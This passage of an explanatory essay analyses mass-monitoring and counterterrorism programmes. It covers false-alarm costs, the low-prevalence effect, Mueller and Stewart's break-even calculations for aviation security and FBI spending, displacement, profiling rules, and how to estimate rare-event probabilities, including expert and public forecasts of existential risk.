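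*Constraint Migration* (Phetmanee, 2026) proves a general version of this for computer-security teams. If the share of alarms that are real stays constant, the number of real cases found rises with the number of alarms until investigators reach their capacity, and then levels off. Under that assumption, extra alarms don't make a team find fewer attacks, contrary to common belief. They do if the share of real alarms falls as the number of alarms rises, as it does in the table. The paper also shows that faster software cannot raise output above the capacity of the slowest stage that humans must perform, so a tool that generates alarms more quickly doesn't help a team that is already behind.

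In counterterrorism, delay matters because plots continue while agents are busy elsewhere. *Terror Queues* (Kaplan, 2010) treats plots as customers in a queue and undercover agents as the staff who serve them. In one example, terrorists start 100 plots a year, and each plot takes a year on average to become an attack. An agent who infiltrates a plot is busy for three months on average before the authorities break it up. With 30 agents, 60 plots a year are stopped in the long run and 40 succeed.

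Kaplan then adds fake plots, which arise from agents' mistakes or from false information that terrorists spread on purpose. Fake plots have the same effect as reducing the agents' ability to detect real ones. If free agents start following fake plots at the same rate as misled agents discover their error, about nine of the 30 agents are following a fake plot at any time. In his example, successful attacks would then rise from 40 to about 52 a year.

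### Why people miss rare targets

People who check alarms may also become less accurate when almost every alarm is false. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of research, cites one large operations centre where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to real attacks. The survey lists analysts becoming less accurate over a shift as one sign of alert fatigue, but its evidence for this comes only from analysts' perceptions and practitioners' reports.

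In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for targets in images somewhat like those baggage screeners see. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe proposed that people who keep correctly answering "no target" begin to give up each search sooner.

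In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) repeated the experiment with 20 young adults, who looked for a tool among photographs of toys, fruit, clothes and birds. Each person saw 1,400 displays. Only half of them could press a key to reverse their previous answer.

| Share of displays with a tool | Missed, no corrections allowed | Missed, corrections allowed |
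|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

Fleck and Mitroff concluded that people had often seen the tool but answered "absent" too quickly. They argued that rarity doesn't increase misses when people can correct themselves. Their data don't fully support that claim, because the miss rate still rose from 4% to 10%, and with only ten people in the group they couldn't tell whether the rise was due to chance. Still, their result suggests that letting screeners go back to the previous bag would be a simple precaution in baggage screening, where inspections last three to five seconds.

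Later research has mostly found the effect to be real and hard to remove. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it in drivers looking for road hazards, in trained radiologists and, in later work by Wolfe and colleagues, in TSA staff. The evidence on radiologists is mixed, since an earlier laboratory study cited by Fleck and Mitroff found no significant effect on their accuracy. In another study, Wolfe's team tried seven remedies, including slower responses and searching in pairs. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback on each answer, helped people find more of the rare targets, and this remedy also increased false alarms. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people with targets in either 10% or 50% of displays and, in *Low prevalence targets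 are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attributed most of the misses to lapses of attention.

The largest drop comes from a game in which players search luggage for 78 kinds of illegal item. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players found 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players have less reason to be careful than airport staff, and they may also have been less familiar with what the rarest items looked like.

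Nine planners among 10,009 names is a rate of 0.09%, which is even lower than the game's cut-off. If investigators recognised only 27% of the planners they checked, B would fall from $10 million to $2.7 million and the threshold would rise to about 0.18%, twice the list's PPV. This assumption is pessimistic for a full investigation, which takes days rather than a glance at a screen, but more plausible for an analyst who spends a few seconds on each alarm before deciding which to pass on.

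Software can also influence human checkers. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* tested people who compared faces with a computer's help. When the computer gave a plain verdict, it made people more willing to declare a match, so they missed more impostors. The researchers did not see this strong shift when the computer gave a similarity score, and they recommend showing officers the score.

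### What a false alarm does to a person

For most people on the list, a false alarm might mean an interview or a few weeks' delay. Brian Kelley, an undercover CIA officer, suffered far more from one. According to CBS News, he was one of the agency's top spy catchers. He uncovered the case against Felix Bloch, an American diplomat suspected of spying for Moscow, but someone warned the Russians about the investigation. The FBI was looking for a Russian agent inside American intelligence, and it concluded that Kelley had given the warning.

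The FBI investigated Brian Kelley, a CIA officer, for four years, as CBS News' *To Catch A Spy* reported. Investigators followed him, interrogated him and told him that he might face a capital charge, according to the Bend Bulletin's *Brian Kelley, 68, U.S. agent accused of being KGB spy* (2011). The Week's *Brian Kelley, 1943–2011* reports that he was suspended for 21 months and that the FBI confronted his friends and family. Interviewers told his daughter, who also worked for the CIA, that he was spying. The FBI cleared Kelley in November 2000, after obtaining a recording of the voice of the real spy, Hanssen, a senior FBI agent.

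Kelley's experience shows how bad a false alarm can be, but he came under suspicion through a targeted investigation, so it is little evidence of how often a mass screen would cause such harm. His case also shows how a false alarm can lead to a missed threat. According to an official report cited by The Washington Times (2011), Hanssen was still supplying secrets to the Russians in the spring of 1999, while the hunt for the spy was under way.

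The National Research Council says that some costs of polygraph testing are impossible to estimate with available knowledge. An agency can count investigators' hours and the salaries of suspended staff, but it can't put a monetary value on the distress of a daughter who is told that her father is a traitor. The council also warns that polygraph programmes may deter people with scarce skills from applying for jobs or staying in them, and an agency can't easily count the scientists who never applied.

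An average estimated from a sample is also unreliable when a few people bear most of the harm. Suppose every false alarm costs $5,000, but one in 1,000 becomes an ordeal that costs the person and their family a further $5 million. An agency that studied 100 cases would probably see no such ordeal and would put C at $5,000. The true average is $10,000, which is above the $9,000 at which it stops being worth investigating the list of 10,009 people.

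## When a monitoring programme pays for itself

The threshold for acting on an alarm leaves out the cost of producing it. By the time a name reaches an investigator, the agency has already built its system and watched 10 million people, and ignoring the name won't recover that cost. Someone deciding whether to start the programme has to include that cost.

The political scientist John Mueller and the civil engineer Mark Stewart have done this for several American counterterrorism measures. Stewart and Mueller (2013), in *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security*, use the same quantities as the argument for monitoring everyone:

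net benefit = p × L × r − C

As before, p is the yearly probability of attack, L the loss and r the risk reduction, while C is again the yearly cost of the whole programme, not of one false alarm. Setting the net benefit to zero gives the break-even probability, the lowest yearly probability of attack at which the measure covers its cost:

break-even p = C / (r × L)

Analysts usually know C fairly well and can at least argue about r and L, but p is very hard to estimate for an attack that has rarely or never happened. An official who knows the break-even probability only has to judge whether the true probability is higher or lower. If more than one attack could happen in a year, p is the expected number of attacks and can exceed 100%.

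### Cockpit barriers and air marshals

Stewart and Mueller consider a repeat of the September 11, 2001 attacks, in which hijackers seize an airliner and crash it into a building. One possible defence is a light secondary barrier between the cabin and the cockpit door. Fitting these barriers to about 6,000 American airliners would cost about $200 million, or $13.5 million a year over 20 years. The Federal Air Marshal Service, which puts armed officers on some flights, cost about $1.2 billion in 2011, including the cost of the seats that airlines gave up.

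They use $50 billion for L. They put the cost of an attack like the one on the Pentagon at about $10 billion and the cost of each aircraft that hit the World Trade Center at about $100 billion.

To estimate r, they first work out how often other security would stop hijackers. They assume that each of 11 layers of security before boarding has a 10% chance of stopping them, passengers 5%, the crew 10%, other police officers on board 1%, and the reinforced cockpit door 75%. If these chances are independent, hijackers get past all of them 6.6% of the time. Adding a barrier as effective as the door would stop three-quarters of those attempts, or 5% of all attempts. Air marshals who were on 10% of flights and never failed would stop less than 0.7% of all attempts, which they round up to 1%.

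| Measure | Yearly cost | Risk reduction | Break-even probability per year |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Secondary cockpit barriers | $13.5 million | 5% | 0.5% |
| Armed pilots | $22 million | 2% | 2% |
| Air marshals | $1.2 billion | 1% | 240% |

The barriers are worth buying if such an attack would otherwise happen once in 200 years, but the marshals are worth their cost only if there would otherwise be more than two attacks a year. Even if the marshals removed twice as much risk and each attack cost twice as much, the break-even rate would be 60% a year.

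These probabilities are easy to misread. Stewart and Mueller define p as the probability of a successful attack without the measure being assessed, but their values of r are shares of all attempts, including the 93% that other security would stop. The 240% therefore counts attacks that would succeed if there were no other defences. Marshals stop 10% of the attacks that would get past everything else, which gives a break-even rate of 24% a year, or about one crash every four years. For the barriers, the equivalent figure is 0.036%, or about once in 2,800 years. The ranking doesn't change, but comparing 240% with the rate of successful hijackings under modern security would give an error of a factor of ten.

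The formula can also be applied to part of a budget. Stewart and Mueller describe a package that adds the barriers, doubles the spending on armed pilots and cuts the marshals' budget by three-quarters. It removes 5.8% of the risk for $357.5 million a year. Restoring the $900 million a year cut from the marshals' budget would raise this to 5.9%. If an attack costs $50 billion, the extra tenth of a percentage point justifies that spending only if there would otherwise be at least 18 attacks a year.

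Stewart and Mueller chose most of the detection rates by judgement, and they concede that the layers may not be independent. Still, the marshals' break-even rate is more than 400 times that of the barriers, so the estimates would have to be badly wrong to reverse the ranking.

### The FBI and homeland security spending

In *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*, Mueller and Stewart (2014) apply the method to whole budgets. By their count, the United States was spending about $75 billion more a year on domestic counterterrorism than before 9/11. Federal agencies accounted for $50 billion of the increase, intelligence for $15 billion, and state and local governments for $10 billion. The FBI's counterterrorism work cost about $3 billion a year.

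They assume that earlier security measures and a more watchful public already removed 45% of the risk, and that the extra $75 billion removed another 50%. For the FBI alone, they assume that it removes 90%. The table shows how often attacks of each size would have to happen, without any counterterrorism measures, for each budget to break even.

| Attack | Assumed loss | Extra $75 billion a year | FBI's $3 billion a year |
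|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fort Hood shooting, 2009 | $100 million | 1,500 a year | 33 a year |
| Boston Marathon bombing, 2013 | $500 million | 300 a year | 7 a year |
| London bombings, 2005 | $5 billion | 30 a year | 2 every 3 years |
| 9/11 | $200 billion | 3 every 4 years | 1 in 60 years |
| Nuclear bomb in a port | $1 trillion | 1 in 7 years | 1 in 300 years |
| Nuclear bomb in central New York | $5 trillion | 1 in 33 years | 1 in 1,500 years |

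Mueller and Stewart conclude that the extra $75 billion was probably too much, because it would have to prevent an implausible number of attacks. They leave the FBI's case open, since some readers may find one 9/11 in 60 years plausible and others may regard 9/11 as an aberration.

The number of attacks needed to justify the extra spending depends heavily on the loss assigned to each one. Mueller and Stewart's earlier *Terror, Security, and Money* (2011) calculated that there would have to be 1,667 attacks a year like the failed car bombing of Times Square in 2010. It assumed a loss of $100 million per attack and a risk reduction of 45%. Their 2014 paper assumes $500 million and 50%, which lowers the number to 300. Both numbers are far larger than anything in the record, so the conclusion holds in both cases, but neither should be quoted without its assumptions.

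Preventing one very large attack can justify more spending than preventing hundreds of small ones. The 2011 paper argues that someone who fears nuclear terrorism should spend money on preventing it, instead of using that fear to justify all security spending. Likewise, a government can't count the full $5 trillion as the benefit of a mass monitoring programme unless the programme would reduce the probability of that particular attack.

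### What the calculation may leave out

Terrorism frightens people, so its death toll may understate the harm. A study for the Department of Homeland Security suggested valuing a life lost to terrorism at twice the usual $6–7 million. Mueller and Stewart keep the usual value and add economic and psychological damage case by case. Their $200 billion estimate of the losses from 9/11 includes about $20 billion for lives, $30 billion for physical damage, and a much larger sum for lost economic output. They point out that the Fort Hood shooting, which killed 13 people, doesn't seem to have caused widespread fear.

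Doubling the value assigned to a life would raise the estimated cost of 9/11 by only a tenth. It would raise the cost of Fort Hood from $100 million to about $185 million, since deaths account for most of that loss, but there would still have to be about 800 such attacks a year for the extra spending to break even.

There is a good case for including the cost of a resulting war in L, because a programme that prevented an attack would also prevent any war that the attack would have set off. Mueller and Stewart leave the wars that followed 9/11 out of their main calculation and observe that the United States paid for both the wars and the extra security. In their 2011 paper, they do consider an attack that leads to a war as expensive as the one in Iraq. Preventing such an attack would justify the extra spending if it would otherwise happen roughly once in 30 years. They answer that a country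 worried about this should find ways to restrain its own overreaction.

Some critics think the government should pay more than the expected loss to avoid a disaster, as people do when they insure their homes. Stewart and Mueller reply that a government can absorb a loss that would ruin a household, and that agencies are supposed to use expected values under American budget rules. Using expected values is reasonable for a loss of $50 billion, but less so for one from which a country might never recover.

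Security may also have prevented attacks that nobody knows about. Mueller and Stewart found 54 known cases since 9/11 of Islamist terrorists planning or committing violence in the United States. The attackers killed 19 people in 12 years, and few of the plots seemed capable of causing $500 million in damage. Officials told Dana Priest of The Washington Post that they had secretly foiled other plots, but gave her nothing when she asked for even a general description to print. Mueller and Stewart also doubt that security made would-be terrorists give up. They note that there were few plots in the months after 9/11, before the new security was in place, and argue that anyone determined to kill could easily have found an unguarded target.

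This evidence doesn't measure deterrence directly, but it makes it hard to believe that the extra spending prevented 150 attacks like the Boston bombing each year, as it would have to do to break even. The FBI, however, could justify its budget by preventing one attack on the scale of 9/11 in 60 years, and 12 quiet years are too few to show whether it will.

### The price of being monitored

In the example of 10 million people, following up the alarms costs about $50 million and averts an expected loss of $90 million, a net gain of $4 for each person monitored. If the harm to each person from lost privacy or greater caution about what they say and read is valued at $20 a year, the total harm is $200 million. The programme then loses $160 million a year, excluding the cost of the computers, even though the alarms were worth following up. To break even on the same basis, it would need the cost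 of an attack to be about $2.8 billion instead of $1 billion.

Watching more people raises this cost, but it raises the benefit only if some of them are planners. Extending the same screen to another 10 million people, none of them planners, would add $250 million in costs with no added benefit.

It is hard to say whether $20 is realistic. Mueller and Stewart mention privacy as a cost but don't put a value on it. Economists who do either ask people what their privacy is worth or watch what they give up to protect it. The results depend on how the choice is set up. In an experiment that Alessandro Acquisti, Leslie John and George Loewenstein described in *What Is Privacy Worth?* (2013), researchers offered shoppers a $10 gift card that nobody could trace or a $12 card that would link purchases to their names. About half of those who started with the $10 card kept it, but only about one in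 ten of those who started with the $12 card gave up the extra $2 for the untraceable one.

A survey about monitoring could easily produce the same kind of gap. If people would pay only $3 a year to avoid being monitored but would demand $20 to accept it, the programme passes a cost-benefit test only if the first figure is used. The second figure seems fairer when a government wants to take away privacy that people already have.

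Other researchers have measured changes in behaviour. In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents about mass surveillance that Edward Snowden had taken from the NSA. Jonathon Penney found in *Chilling Effects: Online Surveillance and Wikipedia Use* (2016) that views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects then fell by roughly 20% to 30%. In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found a smaller drop in Google searches for words that people thought might get them into trouble with the government.

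These studies suggest that innocent people read less about sensitive subjects when they think the government is watching, although other events in 2013 may explain part of the change. They don't estimate a cost per person. Someone who skips an article may lose very little, and that person's own valuation of the loss wouldn't include the damage to public debate, which affects everyone. Reading also fell after existing surveillance was publicised, so a programme that stayed secret might not have this effect.

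Some side effects are easier to price. Mueller and Stewart's 2011 paper cites an estimate that delays and added costs at American airports caused 500 or more extra road deaths a year by leading people to drive instead of fly. The paper values those deaths at $3.2 billion, more than the FBI's whole counterterrorism budget.

### What targeted investigation already achieves

The 90 million dollars in the example is the saving compared with doing nothing. But police already follow tips, recruit informants and look into the associates of known suspects, so a mass programme should get credit only for stopping attacks that these methods would have missed.

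Suppose detectives would have stopped six of the nine flagged planners anyway. The programme then averts an expected $30 million instead of $90 million, which doesn't cover the $50 million cost of the false alarms. If detectives would have stopped none of the nine, the programme averts the full $90 million. A screen with the same PPV can therefore be worth its cost in one country but not in another, depending on how many planners detectives would stop without it.

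In the United States, much of the benefit seems to have come from early, inexpensive measures. Mueller and Stewart quote Michael Sheehan, a former head of counterterrorism for the New York police, who thought that agencies had done the most important work after 9/11 with the capacity they already had. Tips from the public were central to many terrorism prosecutions, and airline passengers stopped one bomber in 2001 and another in 2009. Mueller and Stewart also cite a study of shopping centres in which a system for reporting suspicious packages reduced risk by 60%, while searching bags at the entrance reduced it by 15% and cost far more.

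Targeted surveillance is expensive too. After gunmen attacked a satirical newspaper in Paris in January 2015, people asked why French police had not been closely watching men the authorities already knew as militants. Stewart and Mueller (2015) answer in *Fear and budgets* that full surveillance of one person costs about A$8 million a year (roughly US$6 million at the time), an estimate they call perhaps somewhat high. In the running example, stopping a planner averts an expected loss of $10 million, so surveillance at that price is worthwhile only for someone who is at least 60% likely to be a planner, whereas a person flagged by the mass screen has a 0.09% chance of being one.

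Stewart and Mueller report that American agencies were already following more than 5,000 leads a day and making about 100 terrorism arrests a year. More names would not help agencies this busy, but a mass screen might if they could use it to decide which of their existing suspects to watch.

### Attackers respond to the programme

We have assumed so far that the number of planners stays at ten whatever the government does. In reality, some planners will give up when they learn about a programme and others will change their plans, so the base rate depends partly on the programme itself.

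Suppose that eight of the ten planners give up because they expect the screen to catch them. The screen now flags 1.8 planners on average and still flags 10,000 harmless people, so the PPV falls from 0.09% to 0.018%, which is below the threshold for acting on an alarm. Investigating the list averts $18 million in harm and costs $50 million, so an official who looked only at the alarms would stop investigating. But if word got out that nobody was checking the list, the eight might resume planning. Deterring them averts another $80 million, bringing the programme's total to $98 million. After the cost of investigation, the programme has a net benefit of $48 million if being monitored costs people nothing, but a net loss of $152 million if it costs them $20 each.

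A screen that catches almost nobody may be deterring people very well or not working at all, and we can't tell which from its list of alarms. People must know about the programme to be deterred by it, but knowing about it may also discourage harmless people from reading about terrorism.

The best-known evidence on deterrence comes from airports. In January 1973, American and other airports began screening every passenger with metal detectors, and hijackings fell sharply. In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, Enders and Sandler (1993) analysed quarterly counts of several kinds of international terrorist attack from 1968 to 1988. They allowed the number of each kind of attack to depend on past numbers of the others, and tested whether the numbers shifted when a new policy began. They found that the detectors reduced hijackings and incidents involving diplomats, but that kidnappings,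 other hostage-taking and assassinations increased. According to the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, Enders found that other complex attacks replaced hijackings one for one.

Economists call this displacement. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler (2023), in *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies*, report that the switch seems to have increased casualties, because kidnappings in the 1970s killed or injured more people than hijackings did. They also report that after the American government fortified its embassies, there were fewer attacks on embassy grounds and more on diplomats elsewhere. Hijackings rose again from 1978 to 1981, as some hijackers adapted to the detectors.

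The size of these effects is uncertain because many other things changed in the 1970s. Public Safety Canada, summarising a systematic review, found almost no high-quality evaluations of counterterrorism measures, although it accepts that metal detectors reduce hijackings and may displace attacks. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime-prevention methods, calls airport screening "Promising" for reducing hijackings. That rating counts only hijackings, so it could still hold if another kind of attack replaced each hijacking prevented.

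Displacement can be added to the formula. Let d be the share of prevented attacks that attackers replace with something else, and k the harm of a replacement attack as a fraction of the original. The expected saving is then

p × L × r × (1 − d × k)

A programme saves nothing if an equally harmful attack replaces each one it prevents, and it does net harm if the replacements are worse. But displacement matters little when the replacement is much less destructive. If every hijacker stopped by a cockpit barrier carried out a bombing like Boston's instead, the loss would fall from $50 billion to $500 million, so the barrier would keep 99% of its value. By contrast, a programme that monitors one way of communicating may lose much of its value if planners switch to another and carry out the same attack.

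Stewart and Mueller acknowledge that attackers may adapt but doubt that most do it well. They cite interviews and court records from Britain and Spain in which militants were often poor planners and slow to learn. If they are right, a screen will mostly deter or catch the least capable attackers, and its r will be lower for the catastrophic attacks that usually justify it.

### How often to check the most suspicious people

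Agencies can reduce the cost of a programme by checking suspicious people more often than others. William Press (2009) showed in *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors* that, under certain conditions, checking people in proportion to how suspicious they are is no better than choosing them at random. Under this obvious rule, an agency checks someone who is nine times as suspicious nine times as often.

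Press assumes that exactly one person in a population of N is the target. Let pᵢ now be the known probability that person i is the target. Each check selects person i with probability qᵢ, even if that person has already been checked, as at an airport that keeps no record of earlier searches. Checking the target always identifies them. Hoogstrate and Klaassen (2013) give a clear version of the proof in *Information Weighted Sampling for Detecting Rare Items in Finite Populations*.

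If person i is the target, it takes 1/qᵢ checks on average to find them, just as it takes six rolls on average to get a six. Weighting each possibility by its probability gives the overall average:

average number of checks = p₁/q₁ + p₂/q₂ + … + p_N/q_N

If checks are proportional to suspicion, qᵢ equals pᵢ and every term is 1, so the average is N. If everyone is equally likely to be checked, each qᵢ is 1/N and the average is again N. Profiling in proportion to suspicion doesn't lower the average because the checkers keep returning to the same suspicious but innocent people.

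A small increase in qᵢ lowers the average by pᵢ/qᵢ² per unit of extra checking. If this quantity were larger for one person than for another, shifting some checks to that person would lower the average. The best rule therefore makes it equal for everyone, which means qᵢ is proportional to the square root of pᵢ. Someone nine times as suspicious should be checked three times as often, an example Scientific American's *Face Value* also uses.

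If ten people in a group of 100 are each nine times as likely to be the target as any of the other 90, the probability is 5% for each of the ten and about 0.56% for each of the others.

| How the checkers choose people | Average number of checks to find the target |
|---|---:|
| At random, with repeats | 100 |
| In proportion to suspicion, with repeats | 100 |
| By the square root of suspicion, with repeats | 80 |
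| Most suspicious first, nobody twice | 30.5 |

The square-root rule saves a fifth of the checks and halves the share that falls on each of the ten suspicious people, but working down a list saves far more. Hoogstrate and Klaassen show that a strict order is always at least as good when checkers can put people in order and recognise the target every time. They recommend it for cases such as DNA testing the men in a village after a murder. The square-root rule is for places where people arrive in an uncontrolled order and checkers don't remember them. There, someone who passes the checkpoint three times as often should be a third as likely to be checked on each visit, other things being equal.

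The square-root rule also assumes that checking can go on until it finds the target, but an airport can make only a limited number of checks before the plane leaves. For that reason the statistician Xiao-Li Meng, in *Enhanced Security Checks at Airports* (2012), distinguishes finding the target quickly from minimising the chance that the target escapes. With time for only one check in the example, picking one of the ten most suspicious people finds the target 5% of the time, compared with 1.7% for the square-root rule.

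Press's result therefore isn't a general proof that profiling fails. It also assumes that each person's probability of being an attacker is fixed and known. If attackers learn whom the checkers target and recruit other people, those probabilities will be out of date, and checking only the most suspicious people will be riskier than the table indicates.

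## Estimating the probability of an event that has rarely or never happened

A break-even probability is useful only if an official can judge whether the true probability is above or below it. This is hard for the attacks that would do the most damage, because they have the fewest past cases to count.

In the example of 10 million people, we assumed that 10 of them are planning an attack. If only one is, the screen still flags about 10,000 harmless people, and investigating them still costs $50 million. But the expected loss averted falls from $90 million to $9 million, so the programme no longer covers the cost of its false alarms. Nobody can count the planners in advance, and the number of people flagged is little help in estimating how many there are, because it would be about 10,009 with ten planners and about 10,001 with one.

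### What quiet years can rule out

Suppose that a certain kind of attack has not happened in n years, and that each year had the same probability p of an attack, independently of the others. The chance of n quiet years in a row is then (1 − p)^n. Statisticians often put the upper limit on p at the value that would make such a run only 5% likely:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. After 50 years without an attack, the upper limit is 3/50, or 6% a year. An attack with that probability would happen about once in 17 years on average, but 50 years without one isn't quite enough to exclude it. To show with the same confidence that an attack happens less than once in 60 years, we would need about 180 years without one.

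The limit is not an estimate of p, because fifty years without an attack would be almost certain if p were one in a billion and still more likely than not if p were 1%. To choose a single figure, we need some view of p from before the record began. If we started out thinking that every value of p from 0 to 1 was equally likely, we would now put the chance of an attack next year at 1/(n + 2), or 1.9%, but if we started out thinking that the attack was physically impossible, we would still put it at zero.

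A single recorded attack doesn't narrow the range much. If exactly one happened in 50 years, the same 5% standard rules out only yearly probabilities below about 0.1% or above about 9%. The upper limit is about 90 times the lower one.

The rule also assumes that p stays the same. If somebody published instructions for Bostrom's hypothetical city-destroying invention, p would change that day, and the earlier years without an event would provide very little evidence about the years after.

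### Choosing a reference class

Analysts can get a longer record by including more places. Fifty years without the event in each of 30 countries make 1,500 country-years, which lowers the upper limit to 0.2% a year. But this works only if the countries face about the same risk. The group of cases used to calculate a frequency is called a reference class, and there is usually more than one reasonable choice. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) note that many people doubt whether a unique event can have a probability, while others reply that every event is unique in some way and that the answer depends on how one defines the class.

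The choice can matter a lot for attacks on the scale of 9/11. Mueller and Stewart calculate that the FBI's counterterrorism budget pays for itself if, without it, such an attack would happen at least once every 60 years, or a 1.7% chance per year. The United States had one such attack between 1950 and 2013.

| Years counted | Attacks | Yearly rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2002–2013 | 0 in 12 years | 0% (upper limit 22%) |
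| 2001–2013 | 1 in 13 years | 7.7% |
| 1960–2013 | 1 in 54 years | 1.9% |
| 1950–2013 | 1 in 64 years | 1.6% |

Starting the count in 1950 instead of 1960 turns the budget from worthwhile to wasteful. The 7.7% figure is the least trustworthy, because the only reason to start in 2001 is that the attack happened then.

A better choice of years can't remove another difficulty. In the argument for monitoring, p is the probability of an attack without the programme, but the FBI was at work in all of those years. If it removed 90% of the risk throughout, as Mueller and Stewart assume it does now, a rate of 1.6% with the FBI means about 16% without it. So an official has to know r before estimating p from the historical record.

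### When the calculation itself may be wrong

Sometimes experts calculate a probability from theory instead of counting cases, and the answer can be extremely small. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, ask what such a number is worth. If a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, that is the chance if the report's argument is sound. Write X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound. The probability that matters is

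P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

where P(X | A) is the probability of X if A is true. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The first term is just under one in a billion. The second is a thousandth of a thousandth, or one in a million. The total is therefore about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the report is mistaken. If the report had said one in a trillion, the total would still be about one in a million.

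More than one argument in a thousand is probably flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals, and many flawed papers never need retracting. They distinguish errors of calculation, modelling and theory. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons but got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old before anyone knew about radioactive heating.

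Their main example is the fear that particle colliders might destroy the Earth. A safety analysis for one American collider put that risk below two in a billion per year, using an argument with about 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, more than a million times the reported risk. After the collider had been running for five years, the physicist Max Tegmark and Bostrom found a flaw in the argument. It treated the Earth's long survival as evidence of safety, but people could only ever observe that their own planet had survived.

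That case also shows the method's weak point, its dependence on P(X | not A), which Ord and colleagues admit is the hardest term to estimate. An argument can be wrong without the danger being real. When Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the flaw, they got a risk of less than one in a trillion, lower than the original figure. If P(X | not A) is one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the total in the example is only two in a billion.

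Still, the formula is a good reason to distrust very small numbers. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10^−40 that a black hole from the Large Hadron Collider would cause a disaster. No single argument is reliable enough to support a figure like that. Independent arguments help, because all of them would have to fail. Mangano's published analysis with Steven Giddings gave three arguments in sequence: that such black holes would evaporate, that stable ones could not lose their electric charge, and that stable and neutral ones would either grow too slowly to matter or would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can see.

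The possibility of error should raise an estimate of one in a billion, because a probability that small can hardly fall any further. This holds even though an error might equally well have made the estimate too high. By the same reasoning, the possibility of error should lower an estimate close to 100% and hardly change one in the middle. The formula therefore makes little difference to someone who thinks an attack has a 10% chance of happening this year.

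The possibility that an estimate is wrong matters especially for claims about the screen. Suppose a supplier states a false-positive rate of one in a million, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that its tests were badly flawed and the real rate is 1%. The expected rate is then about 11 in a million, so screening 10 million people would produce about 110 expected false alarms instead of 10.

### Asking people for small probabilities

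Where there is neither a record nor a theory, estimates have to come from people's judgment. The largest attempt to collect such estimates for the worst disasters is a tournament by the Forecasting Research Institute, which the psychologist Philip Tetlock helps to run. It ran from June to October 2022 and brought together experts on particular dangers and "superforecasters", people who have predicted the near future accurately, according to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The 169 participants made and discussed forecasts in four stages, according to a summary by the institute and Rose Hadshar.

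Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described the design in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The organisers spent about six months on definitions, because earlier writers had used "AI risk" for everything from annoyance to extinction. They set aside money for bonuses in 2024 and 2030 to reward accurate answers to short-term questions. That wouldn't work for questions about 2100, so they also asked people to predict what superforecasters and other experts would say, and rewarded them for coming close. But the institute's main results are the forecasters' own beliefs, and it offered no such reward for those.

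The institute also surveyed several hundred members of the public. It later asked them to estimate, in the form "1 in X", the chance of about ten events of known probability, such as dying from lightning (1 in 300,000). The table gives each group's median answer.

| Group | Human extinction by 2100 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Superforecasters | 1% | 0.38% |
| Experts | 6% | 3% |
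| Public, first survey | 5% | 2% |
| Public, with examples and "1 in X" | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 30 million |

The experts' estimate of the existential risk from AI is about eight times the superforecasters'. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that after months of argument, neither side had materially changed the other's views. Changing how the public was asked made a far larger difference, lowering their estimate for AI by a factor of 600,000.

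We don't know which answer was closer to what people believed. The second survey changed both the format and the examples, so we can't tell how much each change affected the answers. When the institute removed the rarest events from the list, several people chose the lowest number that remained, which suggests that "1 in 30 million" meant little more than "very unlikely". The "2%" may have meant the same thing. At the time of the interview, the institute had not tried the second format on experts or superforecasters, who are presumably harder to sway.

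Examples may also make people more accurate. During an interview with 80,000 Hours, Karger asked Luisa Rodriguez, the interviewer, how likely an American was to die from a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez guessed less than one in a million, then changed the answer to one in 70,000 after hearing the figure for lightning. The right answer was about one in 50,000. This is a single answer about an event with good statistics. Researchers can use rare events like this to compare ways of asking, then use the best method for events whose frequency nobody knows. Karger said early results from a few hundred people showed some methods working better than others.

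Nobody has yet shown that skill at ordinary forecasting carries over to tiny probabilities. Karger said that most of the evidence on how to forecast well comes from questions where the true answer lies between 20% and 80%. In an earlier paper, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock warned that tournaments are poorly suited to this subject because forecasters wait so long to learn whether they were right.

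### Forecasts of human-caused epidemics

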